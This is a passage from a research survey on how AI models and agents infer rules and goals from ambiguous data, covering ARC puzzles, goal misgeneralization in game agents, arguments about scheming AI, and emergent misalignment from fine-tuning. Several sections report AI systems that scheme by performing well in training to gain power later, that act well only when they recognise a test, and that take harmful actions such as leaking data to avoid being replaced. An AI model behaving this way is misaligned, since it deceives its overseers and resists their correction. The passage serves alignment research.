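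Researchers have people's stated rules for another set of puzzles. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a few pairs of colored grids demonstrate a transformation, and the solver applies it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced 480 easier test grids of this kind, built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". A few of its puzzles turned out to have more than one reasonable solution.

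Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave these puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for a rule as well as a finished grid. They sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended concept, those that fit the demonstrations in some unintended way, and those that did not fit. For one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to order the shapes by size, break ties by color number, and remove the first two. The prompt represented colors as digits from 0 to 9, and in every demonstration this ordering happened to put the top and bottom objects first, but the rule gave the wrong grid on the test.

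The next table shows the results when models received the grids as digits and could run Python code. The last three columns cover only correct grids, because the researchers had no human rules for incorrect ones. The human figures in those columns also exclude the 19% of rules that were missing or too unclear to classify.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Rule that does not fit |
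|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

On accuracy alone, o3 slightly outperforms people. But its correct answers came from an unintended rule about five times as often as theirs did.

In 52% of the incorrect grids, o3 had stated a rule that fit all the demonstrations but was not the one the puzzle's designers intended. Across correct and incorrect grids, about a third of the rules o3 found that fit the demonstrations were unintended.

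People solved the puzzles as pictures, in which no color is a higher number than another. In a grid of digits, "use the largest number" is a short rule, and finding the object that is out of place takes more work. People might use some of the same shortcuts as the models if they had to read digits, but Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. The digits probably don't fully explain the models' shortcuts, though. When the models received pictures, 27% of the rules that fit the examples were unintended, compared with 30% when they received digits (both averaged over the 16 concepts). But the models could use Python to process the pictures, so they may sometimes still have worked from numbers.

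The gap between accuracy and stated rules also reversed with pictures, where o3 produced the correct grid for only 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. It often misjudged the size of a grid or the position of an object, so its accuracy understated how often it had inferred the right task.

Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids. The overall shares of intended and unintended rules stayed about the same across runs, but a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases. A single answer is therefore a poor guide to a model's bias.

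Newer models have since replaced all three. Beger and colleagues ran a small test on one of them, GPT-5.2, replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "#". Its accuracy on the original ARC puzzles fell from 77–81% to 63–67%. They suggest that the model had learned to rely on the usual digits, though unfamiliar symbols might also be harder to process. They did not classify the model's rules in this test, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 chose unintended rules as often as o3 had.

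In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), people also misgeneralized rules in similar tasks, though they could often explain their reasoning coherently.

### The rule a model states and the rule it applies

Sorting a model's stated rules is useful only if its answers follow them. In Beger and colleagues' study, the answers nearly always did. With digits, 98% of o3's finished grids matched the stated rule, as did 94% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's. In Loo and colleagues' study, GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rules about 96% of the time.

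Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024), in *An Incomplete Loop*, found a much looser connection between the rules models propose and the predictions they make. They gave models five input-output pairs from a function such as 20x − 13. The models either predicted the output for a new input directly or proposed a formula first. GPT-3.5's direct predictions were essentially no more likely to be right when its proposed formula was right (correlation 0.001). Correlations were also generally low for an invented language of color words, and positive but small for translation to and from Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers.

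Two different points determine a straight line, so these prompts were not ambiguous. The mismatch may therefore come from calculation errors rather than from using one rule while stating another. The models followed a given rule much more easily than they inferred one. GPT-4 Turbo predicted 30% of the outputs correctly from examples alone and 96% when the prompt included the function.

The studies also differ in whether the model stated its rule and gave its answer in the same response. In the studies by Loo and by Beger it did, so the model could follow what it had just written. Liu and colleagues compared a rule from one response with an answer from another. Close agreement between a rule and an answer in the same response does not show that the model would have used that rule if nobody had asked it to state one.

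Asking a model to state its rule may change how it labels objects. When Loo and colleagues had GPT-4 state a rule first, its accuracy fell from 98.7% to 93.4% on rules about the object alone, and from 73.7% to 68.7% on the other rules. This is consistent with GPT-4 labeling objects partly by something it doesn't put into words, although the difference in prompts could also have contributed to the drop.

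When a user asks a model which task it inferred, the rule it states is therefore a fairly good guide to its answers in the same response, but a less reliable guide to answers it gives without stating a rule. Tests on conflict items should include prompts that do not ask for the rule.

### One demonstration against seven

Everyday prompts sometimes contain a mistake, and then no simple rule fits all the examples. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) studied how models respond to such prompts in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*. In one task, the model has to infer from solved examples which operation, such as addition, an unknown operator stands for. The researchers changed one example to follow a different operation, such as 3 ? 5 = 15 among examples like 4 ? 2 = 6 and 1 ? 7 = 8. Another task used made-up words for real concepts. They tested four small models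 from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights.

A single odd example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by 58 at most. Accuracy still fell when seven examples followed the main rule and only one departed from it. When the odd example turned a right answer into a wrong one in the operator task, the wrong answer followed the odd operation 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B, so these errors were not simply random.

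A Bayesian learner that allows for mistakes would hardly react to one contrary example among eight. Suppose it starts with two equally likely operations and assumes each example follows the true one with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. Each example then doubles the odds in favor of the operation it follows. With seven examples for one operation and one for the other, the net advantage is six examples, so the odds are 2⁶, or 64 to 1. A learner that assumed a lower but nonzero error rate would be even more confident.

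By contrast, text-davinci-002 kept labeling reviews by sentiment even though half of the examples contradicted that rule. A strong prior for sentiment could explain that result. But a weak prior alone can't explain why one example in eight has so much influence here, because the calculation above already gives the two operations equal priors.

An odd example seems to lower accuracy partly because the models give some examples more weight than others. The size of the drop depended on the odd example's position, although the order carried no information about the operation. Jiao and colleagues also detected both operations in the models' internal activity, and the final layers gave some probability to each. Disabling a few attention heads improved accuracy on prompts with an odd example by at most 11%. Larger models, or ones that reason before answering, could check each example in turn and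 might cope better.

### Equal accuracy and unequal bias

Models and people both learn rules with short formulas more easily than rules with long ones, and both do better when a rule concerns a single object than when it involves a whole set. Most of this agreement is in average accuracy, which is weak evidence about whether they would choose the same rule when several fit the examples.

To separate accuracy from similarity to people, Loo and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Gemma 7B on the correct labels and another on the labels people had given, including their mistakes. They then compared both versions with people's answers, object by object, on new lists. The version trained on correct labels was 92.7% accurate over the last quarter of the objects, compared with 83.5% for people, but it explained only 57.6% of the variance in people's answers. The version trained on people's labels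 was less accurate but explained 84.8% of the variance, more than the Bayesian model did.

The second version therefore made many of the same mistakes as people, at similar points in the list, but it had to learn this from human answers. Unlike people, it never learned the rule "same color as another object". On two rules about majority and minority colors, which were unlike any in its training, it behaved almost exactly as it had before the fine-tuning.

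Accuracy is least informative when the test resembles the demonstrations. On positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews, a person who labels by sentiment and a model that labels by topic would both score 100%. On conflict items where sentiment is the intended rule for half and topic for the other half, both would score 50% despite disagreeing on every item.

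## Goal misgeneralization in trained agents

Training can leave an agent's goal ambiguous, just as the film and restaurant prompt leaves the labeling rule ambiguous. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its network to make well-rewarded actions more likely. If two goals require the same actions throughout training, we can't tell from the reward which one the agent has learned. When the agent later meets a situation where the goals conflict, it may competently pursue the wrong one, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

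### Two objectives with the same best policies

Friedl and colleagues define this kind of ambiguity formally. A policy, π, specifies what an agent does in every situation. Let *U* be the objective that the developers reward, and let *Ũ* be a different one. A distribution, σ, is one way in which the environment can vary, such as a way of placing rewards in the levels of a game, and *S* is the set of distributions available for training. Training is ambiguous between *U* and *Ũ* if

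$$\arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde{U}] \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in S.$$

Two objectives, *U* and *Ũ*, are ambiguous on a distribution σ when the same policies have the highest expected score under both, even if the scores themselves differ. The ambiguity becomes harmful when *Ũ* *substantially diverges* from *U*, meaning that on some distribution, every policy that is best by *Ũ* does very badly by *U*.

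Friedl and colleagues then prove a lemma about training methods that may produce any agent that does as well as possible on every training distribution. If training is ambiguous between *U* and a substantially divergent *Ũ*, such a method may produce an agent that pursues *Ũ* in new situations. This is because an agent that always pursues *Ũ* capably also does as well as possible by *U* in training, so it is one of the agents the method may produce.

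The conclusion contains "may" because the premise does, and the lemma doesn't establish how likely misgeneralization is. The inductive biases of real training methods could make the misgeneralizing agent almost certain to appear, or so unlikely that it never does.

Mistakes in the feedback can resolve the ambiguity in favor of the wrong objective. In the earlier example of an agent trained on verdicts about code, if the engineer makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, predicting the engineer's opinion is the only objective that fits all the verdicts. Friedl and colleagues prove that every sufficiently capable agent then reproduces the engineer's judgments, regardless of its inductive bias.

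### The coin at the end of the level

The first experimental demonstrations came from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best-known uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the enemies and crossed the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

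An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so the share of coins it collects is a poor measure of its goal. In a later experiment with the game, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and made the coin invisible, their agent earned almost the same reward as before. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than they estimated an agent that can't see it would, so the coin may have had some influence.

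Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing so in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure rate, and higher percentages reduced it further. Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position within the last fifth of every level, and their agent learned to reach coins anywhere.

A little variety in training helped less in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained the mouse with the cheese always in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they trained it with the cheese placed at random within a larger region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

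They found similar behavior in two other mazes:

| Environment | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward at a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the yellow gem |
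| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The maze with a line resembles the experiments on shape and color. The agent chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 tests, after the researchers excluded those in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. It therefore chose by color, whereas people and vision-language models tend to choose by shape. One pair of objects isn't enough to establish a general color bias, but the result suggests that a preference found in one kind of learner may not hold in another.

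In the maze with keys and chests, the agent earned a reward only for opening a chest, which used up one key. When keys were scarce, an agent that collected every key did well. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn such substitute goals, or *proxies*, when the proxy depends on simpler features than the intended goal or when the agent has more chances to achieve it. They did not test these explanations separately.

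The CoinRun agent's behavior fits "run to the end of the level", but the agent might instead have been heading for the wall that the coin always lay next to. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

The agent's network had two outputs, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. Although the two shared most of their network and learned from the same levels, the actor behaved as if the goal were to move right, while the critic's estimates fit the goal of reaching the wall.

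### A language model that asks for the value of 6

Shah and colleagues extend the idea of goal misgeneralization to any system that learns. They consider a model's behavior consistent with a goal if the model does well at the corresponding task, whether or not it represents the goal internally. To count as goal misgeneralization, the model's behavior in a new situation must fit a different goal even though the model could do the intended task, perhaps after a little tuning. If it couldn't, the failure would be one of capability.

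One of their examples uses Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights that is now several generations old. The prompt contained ten short dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as *q* + *f*. The computer asks the user for the value of each letter, one at a time, and then gives the answer. Every expression had exactly two unknowns. The researchers then tested Gopher on expressions with zero, one, two, and three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each.

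When an expression had one or three unknowns, Gopher generally asked for the values it needed and then answered. When there were none, it tended to ask a needless question first. Given 6 + 2, for example, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user replied. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

This is in-context learning because Gopher picked up the task from the prompt, but it also meets the definition of goal misgeneralization. The ten dialogues act as the training data, and both "ask only for what you need" and "ask at least once, then answer" fit all of them. An expression without letters is a conflict item because only the second rule calls for a question. Gopher's answer of 8 shows that it could still do the arithmetic on such an expression, so the problem lay in the goal it had inferred. A companion post, *More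 examples of goal misgeneralization*, also presents the case as evidence that the phenomenon isn't limited to reinforcement learning.

The prompt was less ambiguous than its examples, because its opening lines mentioned expressions with "zero or more unknown variables" and said that the computer gives the value once it knows all the variables. A careful reader would have answered 8 at once. Gopher seems to have followed the pattern in the dialogues over the description. It may also have copied their format, in which the computer's first reply is always a question. The definition covers that possibility too, though "goal" is a strong word for copying a format. Shah and colleagues did not fine-tune Gopher on the dialogues, so the example does not show whether doing so would have produced the same unnecessary questions.

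### Agents with more than one goal

An agent's behavior can also fall between two goals. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent in a simple grid earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which protected it but earned no reward. Some agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present. "Prefer shields while there are monsters" and "always prefer shields" both worked well in such short episodes.

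In tests lasting 200 steps, the agents often destroyed all the monsters, after which shields were useless. Agents trained on short episodes kept collecting shields instead of apples, but less consistently than the rule "always prefer shields" would predict. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered periods without monsters during training, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

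Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied agents in a simple environment where the researchers could specify only some of the goals explicitly. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and their choice of goal was often inexplicable. The researchers tentatively attribute this to *implicit goal conditioning*, in which subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues at a given moment. An agent that looks inconsistent may therefore be following a rule that depends on a feature nobody recorded, much like the BERT classifiers that judged sentences by the position of the word *any*. Averaging results over many test levels would hide such a rule.

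Mixtures also make it harder to decide whether an agent is pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues' formal test uses an agent's path to compare whether it is trying to reach some goal or merely reacting to what is in front of it. In a small grid, the test gave a 99.99% probability that a path to the wrong goal was goal-directed, and a 7% probability for a mostly random path. But the researchers constructed these paths themselves, each with at most one goal, so the test has not been tried on agents like Dorn and colleagues'.

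### Choosing training levels by regret

By Friedl and colleagues' definition, a single level where the coin is not at the end can remove the ambiguity, because running to the end is then no longer an optimal policy. Agents can still learn the wrong goal if such levels are rare. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that this happens because training in practice finds only approximately optimal policies.

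Suppose that a mouse can earn at most 1 in each maze and that the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns the most it can in those mazes and loses at most 1 in each of the others. Its average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible, so training that gets only that close to the optimum could produce this mouse. Like Friedl and colleagues' lemma, this result shows that misgeneralization is possible, but not that it is likely.

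The remedy that Abdel Sadek and colleagues study is to choose training levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible expected reward in a level and what the agent gets. If *V*(π, θ) is the expected reward of policy π in level θ, then

$$\text{regret}(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \theta) - V(\pi, \theta).$$

An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce its regret there. For the mouse that always goes to the corner, the adversary would pick mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the mouse's regret can be as high as 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of the same levels. This guarantee applies only if training gets the policy that close to the lowest worst-case regret.

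They tested the idea in three small mazes, varying the share of levels in which the intended goal and the proxy conflicted. With ordinary training, the mouse looking for cheese went to the corner unless about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The maze with keys and chests also required about 10%. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues needed 2% in CoinRun, so there seems to be no general threshold.

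The regret-based methods kept a collection of levels with high estimated regret and trained on them repeatedly. Only 1% of the underlying levels had the cheese outside the corner, but all of these methods taught the mouse to go to the cheese, while ordinary training taught it to go to the corner. The reward and type of network were the same, so the choice of levels caused the different results.

The methods have two main weaknesses. First, if levels that separate the goals are extremely rare, the adversary may never find one to repeat. A method that edits existing levels worked even when none of the original levels separated the goals, provided that its edits could create some that did. Second, calculating regret requires the best possible reward, which the methods usually estimate from the highest score the agent has achieved in a level. When a maze has few chests, the agent rarely gets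 a high score by chance, so the estimate can be badly wrong. One regret-based method did worse than ordinary training in that environment for this reason. When the researchers calculated the best possible reward exactly, the same method was robust in all three environments, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

Choosing levels by regret works by making the data less ambiguous, and it needs a correct reward in the rare levels where the goals conflict. The experiments don't show what the agent would learn if the goals agreed in every level.

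### Counting goals and weighing them

These experiments compare an intended goal with one or two alternatives. Counting arguments are more ambitious because they cover every goal that fits the training. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes their general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) applies this form of argument to *schemers*, AI systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later.

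1. A model that is not a schemer needs one of a few fairly specific goals to earn a high reward.
2. A schemer can earn a high reward with almost any long-term goal, as long as scheming is a good way to gain power.
3. So, among the possible models that earn a high reward, more are schemers than not.
4. Other things being equal, training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doubts the last step, because training may favor one class of models over another. Counting restaurants is a poor way to guess where Bob ate, for example, because he may prefer Mexican food even if there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith puts more trust in a "hazy" version, in which there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think that training avoids it.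 After weighing other considerations too, Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance that ordinary training would produce a schemer if the system is somewhat better than human-level, pursues goals and understands its own situation.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalize, because many more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new data than succeed. In one experiment they cite, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible pairs. Almost every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers on other pairs, but trained networks do generalize.

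Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained neural networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on the same problem, although it passed close to many solutions that do poorly on new data.

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favor any. The probabilities then depend on how someone divides up the outcomes. For example, any event has a probability of one half if the only outcomes listed are that it happens or it doesn't. The number of goals depends on the language used to describe them, as simplicity does. The no-free-lunch theorem also relies on equal weights.

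The dispute is easier to see with explicit weights. Let *w(g)* be how likely training is to produce goal *g*, relative to the other goals that fit. The probability of ending up in a class of goals *C* is then

$$P(C \mid \text{training}) = \frac{\sum_{g \in C,\; g \text{ fits}} w(g)}{\sum_{g \text{ fits}} w(g)}.$$

Counting the goals that fit the training data gives them all equal weight. Suppose a million unintended goals fit, each with a weight of 1. If the intended goal has a weight of ten million, training produces it 91% of the time. If its weight is 1,000, training produces it 0.1% of the time. How often training produces the intended goal therefore depends on the weights as well as the number of goals.

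Carlsmith similarly argues that giving some goals more weight can quickly make up for their being outnumbered. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for each goal of any other kind, and each training step could halve the possibilities, 100 steps would make up the difference. That is very few in a large training run.

Defenders of the counting argument can also count settings of a network's weights instead of functions. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay notes that a simple function corresponds to more settings than a complicated one does, so this count would predict that networks generalize. This would address the comparison with addition, but defenders could no longer treat all goals as equally likely, and someone would still have to work out how many settings correspond to schemers.

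Belrose and Pope's examples show that training favors some of the functions that fit the data over others, but they are much weaker evidence that it favors the intended goal. The CoinRun agent generalized well to new levels as long as the coin was at the end, and "move right" is a simple pattern but the wrong one. Another commenter points out that when 2% of the coins were placed elsewhere, the agent learned to go for the coin, even though countless strange policies would also have fit the training levels. In both cases training seems to have found something simple, and whether that was the intended goal depended on the levels.

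Belrose and Pope also question whether networks have goals that can be counted. In their view, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and a goal is only a convenient description of the resulting behavior. The mismatch between the CoinRun agent's actor and critic fits this view, as do Dorn and colleagues' mixtures. But even if the view is correct, misgeneralization is no less likely, because the agent runs past the coin whether or not it really has a goal.

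### What each side would need to show

Carlsmith's side needs evidence about the total weight of schemer-like goals under real training. Researchers could train many models on the same ambiguous data from different random starting points and record how often each goal appears. The tasks would have to be representative. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. They suggest taking features that stayed fixed during training and measuring what fraction of them cause misgeneralization when they change.

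The case for schemers also depends on how strongly training favors simple goals. Carlsmith thinks the advantage of a simple goal may be very small. If a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of its capacity to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each takes up no more than about a millionth of the total. A schemer would need to understand those concepts anyway to perform well. It would also have to do extra reasoning about when to cooperate, and Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

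Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting the counting argument removes a reason to expect schemers, but it does not justify such a low number. That would take evidence that training favors intended goals in situations where they conflict with the alternatives, including in models capable of scheming. Belrose and Pope briefly propose two biases that might help justify their estimate. First, deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would be bad at long chains of if-then reasoning. This argument is weaker for models that reason at length in text, because they can carry out a long chain one step at a time. Second, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior sharply when it sees an opportunity.

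Tests on conflict items would be less informative about schemers than about agents in games. The CoinRun agent had no notion of being in a test, but a schemer that recognizes a test has a reason to act as intended. Good behavior could then come from either a schemer or a model with the intended goal, so Carlsmith also wants evidence from inside the model.

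## Fine-tuning language models on data with several readings

Fine-tuning data can fit more than one rule, as game levels do when the coin is always at the end. Developers can add examples that fit only one of the rules, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. They can also keep the same examples and change either what the model learned beforehand or the instruction that comes with each example. Because the examples are the same, they can't explain any resulting difference in how the model generalizes.

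### Two reasons for the same cheese preferences

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, fine-tuned models on chats in which an assistant states its cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences have at least three readings. The assistant may value affordable things, value things associated with America, or just like those cheeses.

A model spec is a document that describes how a developer wants a model to behave. Li and colleagues wrote two specs, one that explained the cheese preferences by affordability and one that explained them by pro-American values. They then took these steps:

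1. They started with two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, before any training as an assistant.
2. They trained each copy on a varied set of synthetic documents that discuss one of the two specs. This stage is the "midtraining", because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.
3. They fine-tuned both copies on the same chats about cheese.

Li and colleagues tested the models on subjects that the chats did not cover. For affordability, they measured how often a model preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion. For pro-American values, they measured how often it took pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Over four training runs, each copy generalized to the value in its own spec. Models trained on the documents but not fine-tuned on the cheese chats showed the values less strongly, so the chats also contributed to the result.

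In Bayesian terms, the chats are about equally likely under both values, and the documents change the prior. But the two measures don't make the models choose between the values, because a model could prefer both cheap things and American ones. Asking the models to choose between an expensive American product and a cheap foreign one would be a stricter test.

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more realistic problem, in which a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. The spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data were short conversations that followed the spec and included no email agents.

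Documents and fine-tuning together reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning without the documents, on conversations that included written reasoning, left the rates at 48% and 14%. Without the documents, the models needed roughly 10 to 60 times as many conversations to do about as well. With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them, but both methods brought harmful actions so close to zero that the test was too easy to show any remaining difference.

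These results are less clearly about ambiguity than those of the cheese experiment, because the documents discussed self-preservation, which is what the test measures. The models could have learned the right behavior directly from the documents instead of using them to interpret the conversations. A comparison of three specs with the same five rules suggests that reasons matter. One spec gave only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and the third instead added more detailed rules, about as long in total as the reasons. After training on the bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B misused its own safety policies to justify harmful actions at a rate of 20%. The rate was 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the reasons.

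### Documents without matching demonstrations

A related method had much less effect in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). The researchers took a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which AI systems face a choice and act well, and another on documents in which they act badly. A third copy received neither set. The researchers then trained all three copies to reason, mostly on mathematics and code.

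On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the three copies scored in the expected order, though the differences tended to fade with reasoning training. In chat tests, the two copies trained on documents scored about the same on all but two measures, and the copy trained on documents about bad behavior scored better on one of those two. In tests where the models acted as agents, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

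The amount of text probably doesn't explain why this method did worse. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each set of documents, while Li and colleagues used 41 million when they varied the amount of fine-tuning. But the content differed, with Li and colleagues' documents giving reasons for particular behaviors and OpenAI's telling stories about AI systems in general.

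The training that followed the documents may matter more. Li and colleagues then trained their models on demonstrations of the behavior that the documents had explained. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so its models were not trained on demonstrations of good conduct that the documents could help interpret. The two results are therefore compatible. It remains unclear whether the values from a spec would persist through long reasoning training. OpenAI lists knowledge of a model's spec among the kinds of data to try next.

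### A narrow and a broad reading of insecure code

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a coding request with code that had a security flaw and didn't mention the flaw. When asked about other subjects, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

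The training examples fit a narrow reading, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "behave badly". Both readings call for insecure code when the user asks for code, so only other kinds of question can distinguish them. On the study's eight main questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, so it followed neither reading consistently. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers had picked those questions afterward because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Most answers therefore fit the narrow reading, even though GPT-4o is the model that made the effect famous.

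It is still surprising that the broad reading had any influence, since the narrow one describes the data more exactly. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied this in models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They found that a model can learn to give such advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere, but that ordinary training tends to produce the broad solution. Betley, Cocola and colleagues report one reason from that work: the narrow solution requires a bigger overall change to the weights (a larger parameter norm) for the same performance on the training data. Soligo, Turner and colleagues also found the broad solution more stable, since small disturbances to the weights harmed it less.

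A preference for small weights had a similar effect in the linear model of the film and restaurant reviews, where it favored sentiment or topic depending on how someone had coded the features. In a language model, pretraining determines how the features are coded. If pretraining has given the model a strong feature for bad behavior in general and only a weak one for bad behavior limited to medicine, the broad solution will need a smaller change.

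### How common the broad reading is

Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether the effect of insecure code extends beyond GPT-4o. They reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and repeated this with a second random seed. The models completed 240 openings such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another model scored the results from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how much lower the version trained on insecure code scored. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

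| Model | Weights | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The other seven models showed no significant effect. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that only two of the 12, the first two in the table, are consistently affected. That count depends partly on the threshold for significance. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's gap of 1.34 was not significant, although two smaller gaps for Qwen3-235B were. Larger models tended to have larger gaps (a correlation of 0.67), mainly because of the models with more than 200 billion weights.

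The effect also appeared late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model at intervals and looked for the last version without a significant gap. In the seven runs that ended with a significant gap, that version had on average already learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. They therefore describe emergent misalignment as a product of overtraining, which developers can usually avoid by stopping earlier. However, the effect may have begun before this point, because a gap can grow for some time before it becomes significant.

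If the broad solution is easier to learn, it should appear early in training. It did when models were fine-tuned on bad medical advice, the kind of data that Soligo, Turner and colleagues had used. All 12 models became significantly misaligned, on average 39% of the way through training, and stopping early enough to prevent this always meant losing more than a tenth of the skill being trained. But reckless medical advice is close to what the test measures. A model that had learned only to give people dangerous advice would score badly on questions about safety and harm, even if it had not learned to behave badly in general.

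The narrow and broad readings may be two ends of a scale. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the original model's internal activity on 822 test prompts with its average activity on the fine-tuning data. The further a prompt's activity was from that average, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. It would probably be weaker for single prompts, because the researchers averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 before calculating it and reported the layer of each network where it was strongest. The result still indicates that misalignment spreads mainly to questions that the original model already represents similarly to the fine-tuning data.

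The form of the data matters too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports that misalignment fell by about half on average when the researchers rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. In the same paper, training on insecure code made four models with 27 to 32 billion weights give harmful answers to ordinary users' prompts. These models are far smaller than the ones Schreiber and Goldstein found to be consistently affected. The two papers used different prompts and scores, and only Schreiber and Goldstein subtracted the effect of training on secure code, so it is unclear how much the results disagree.

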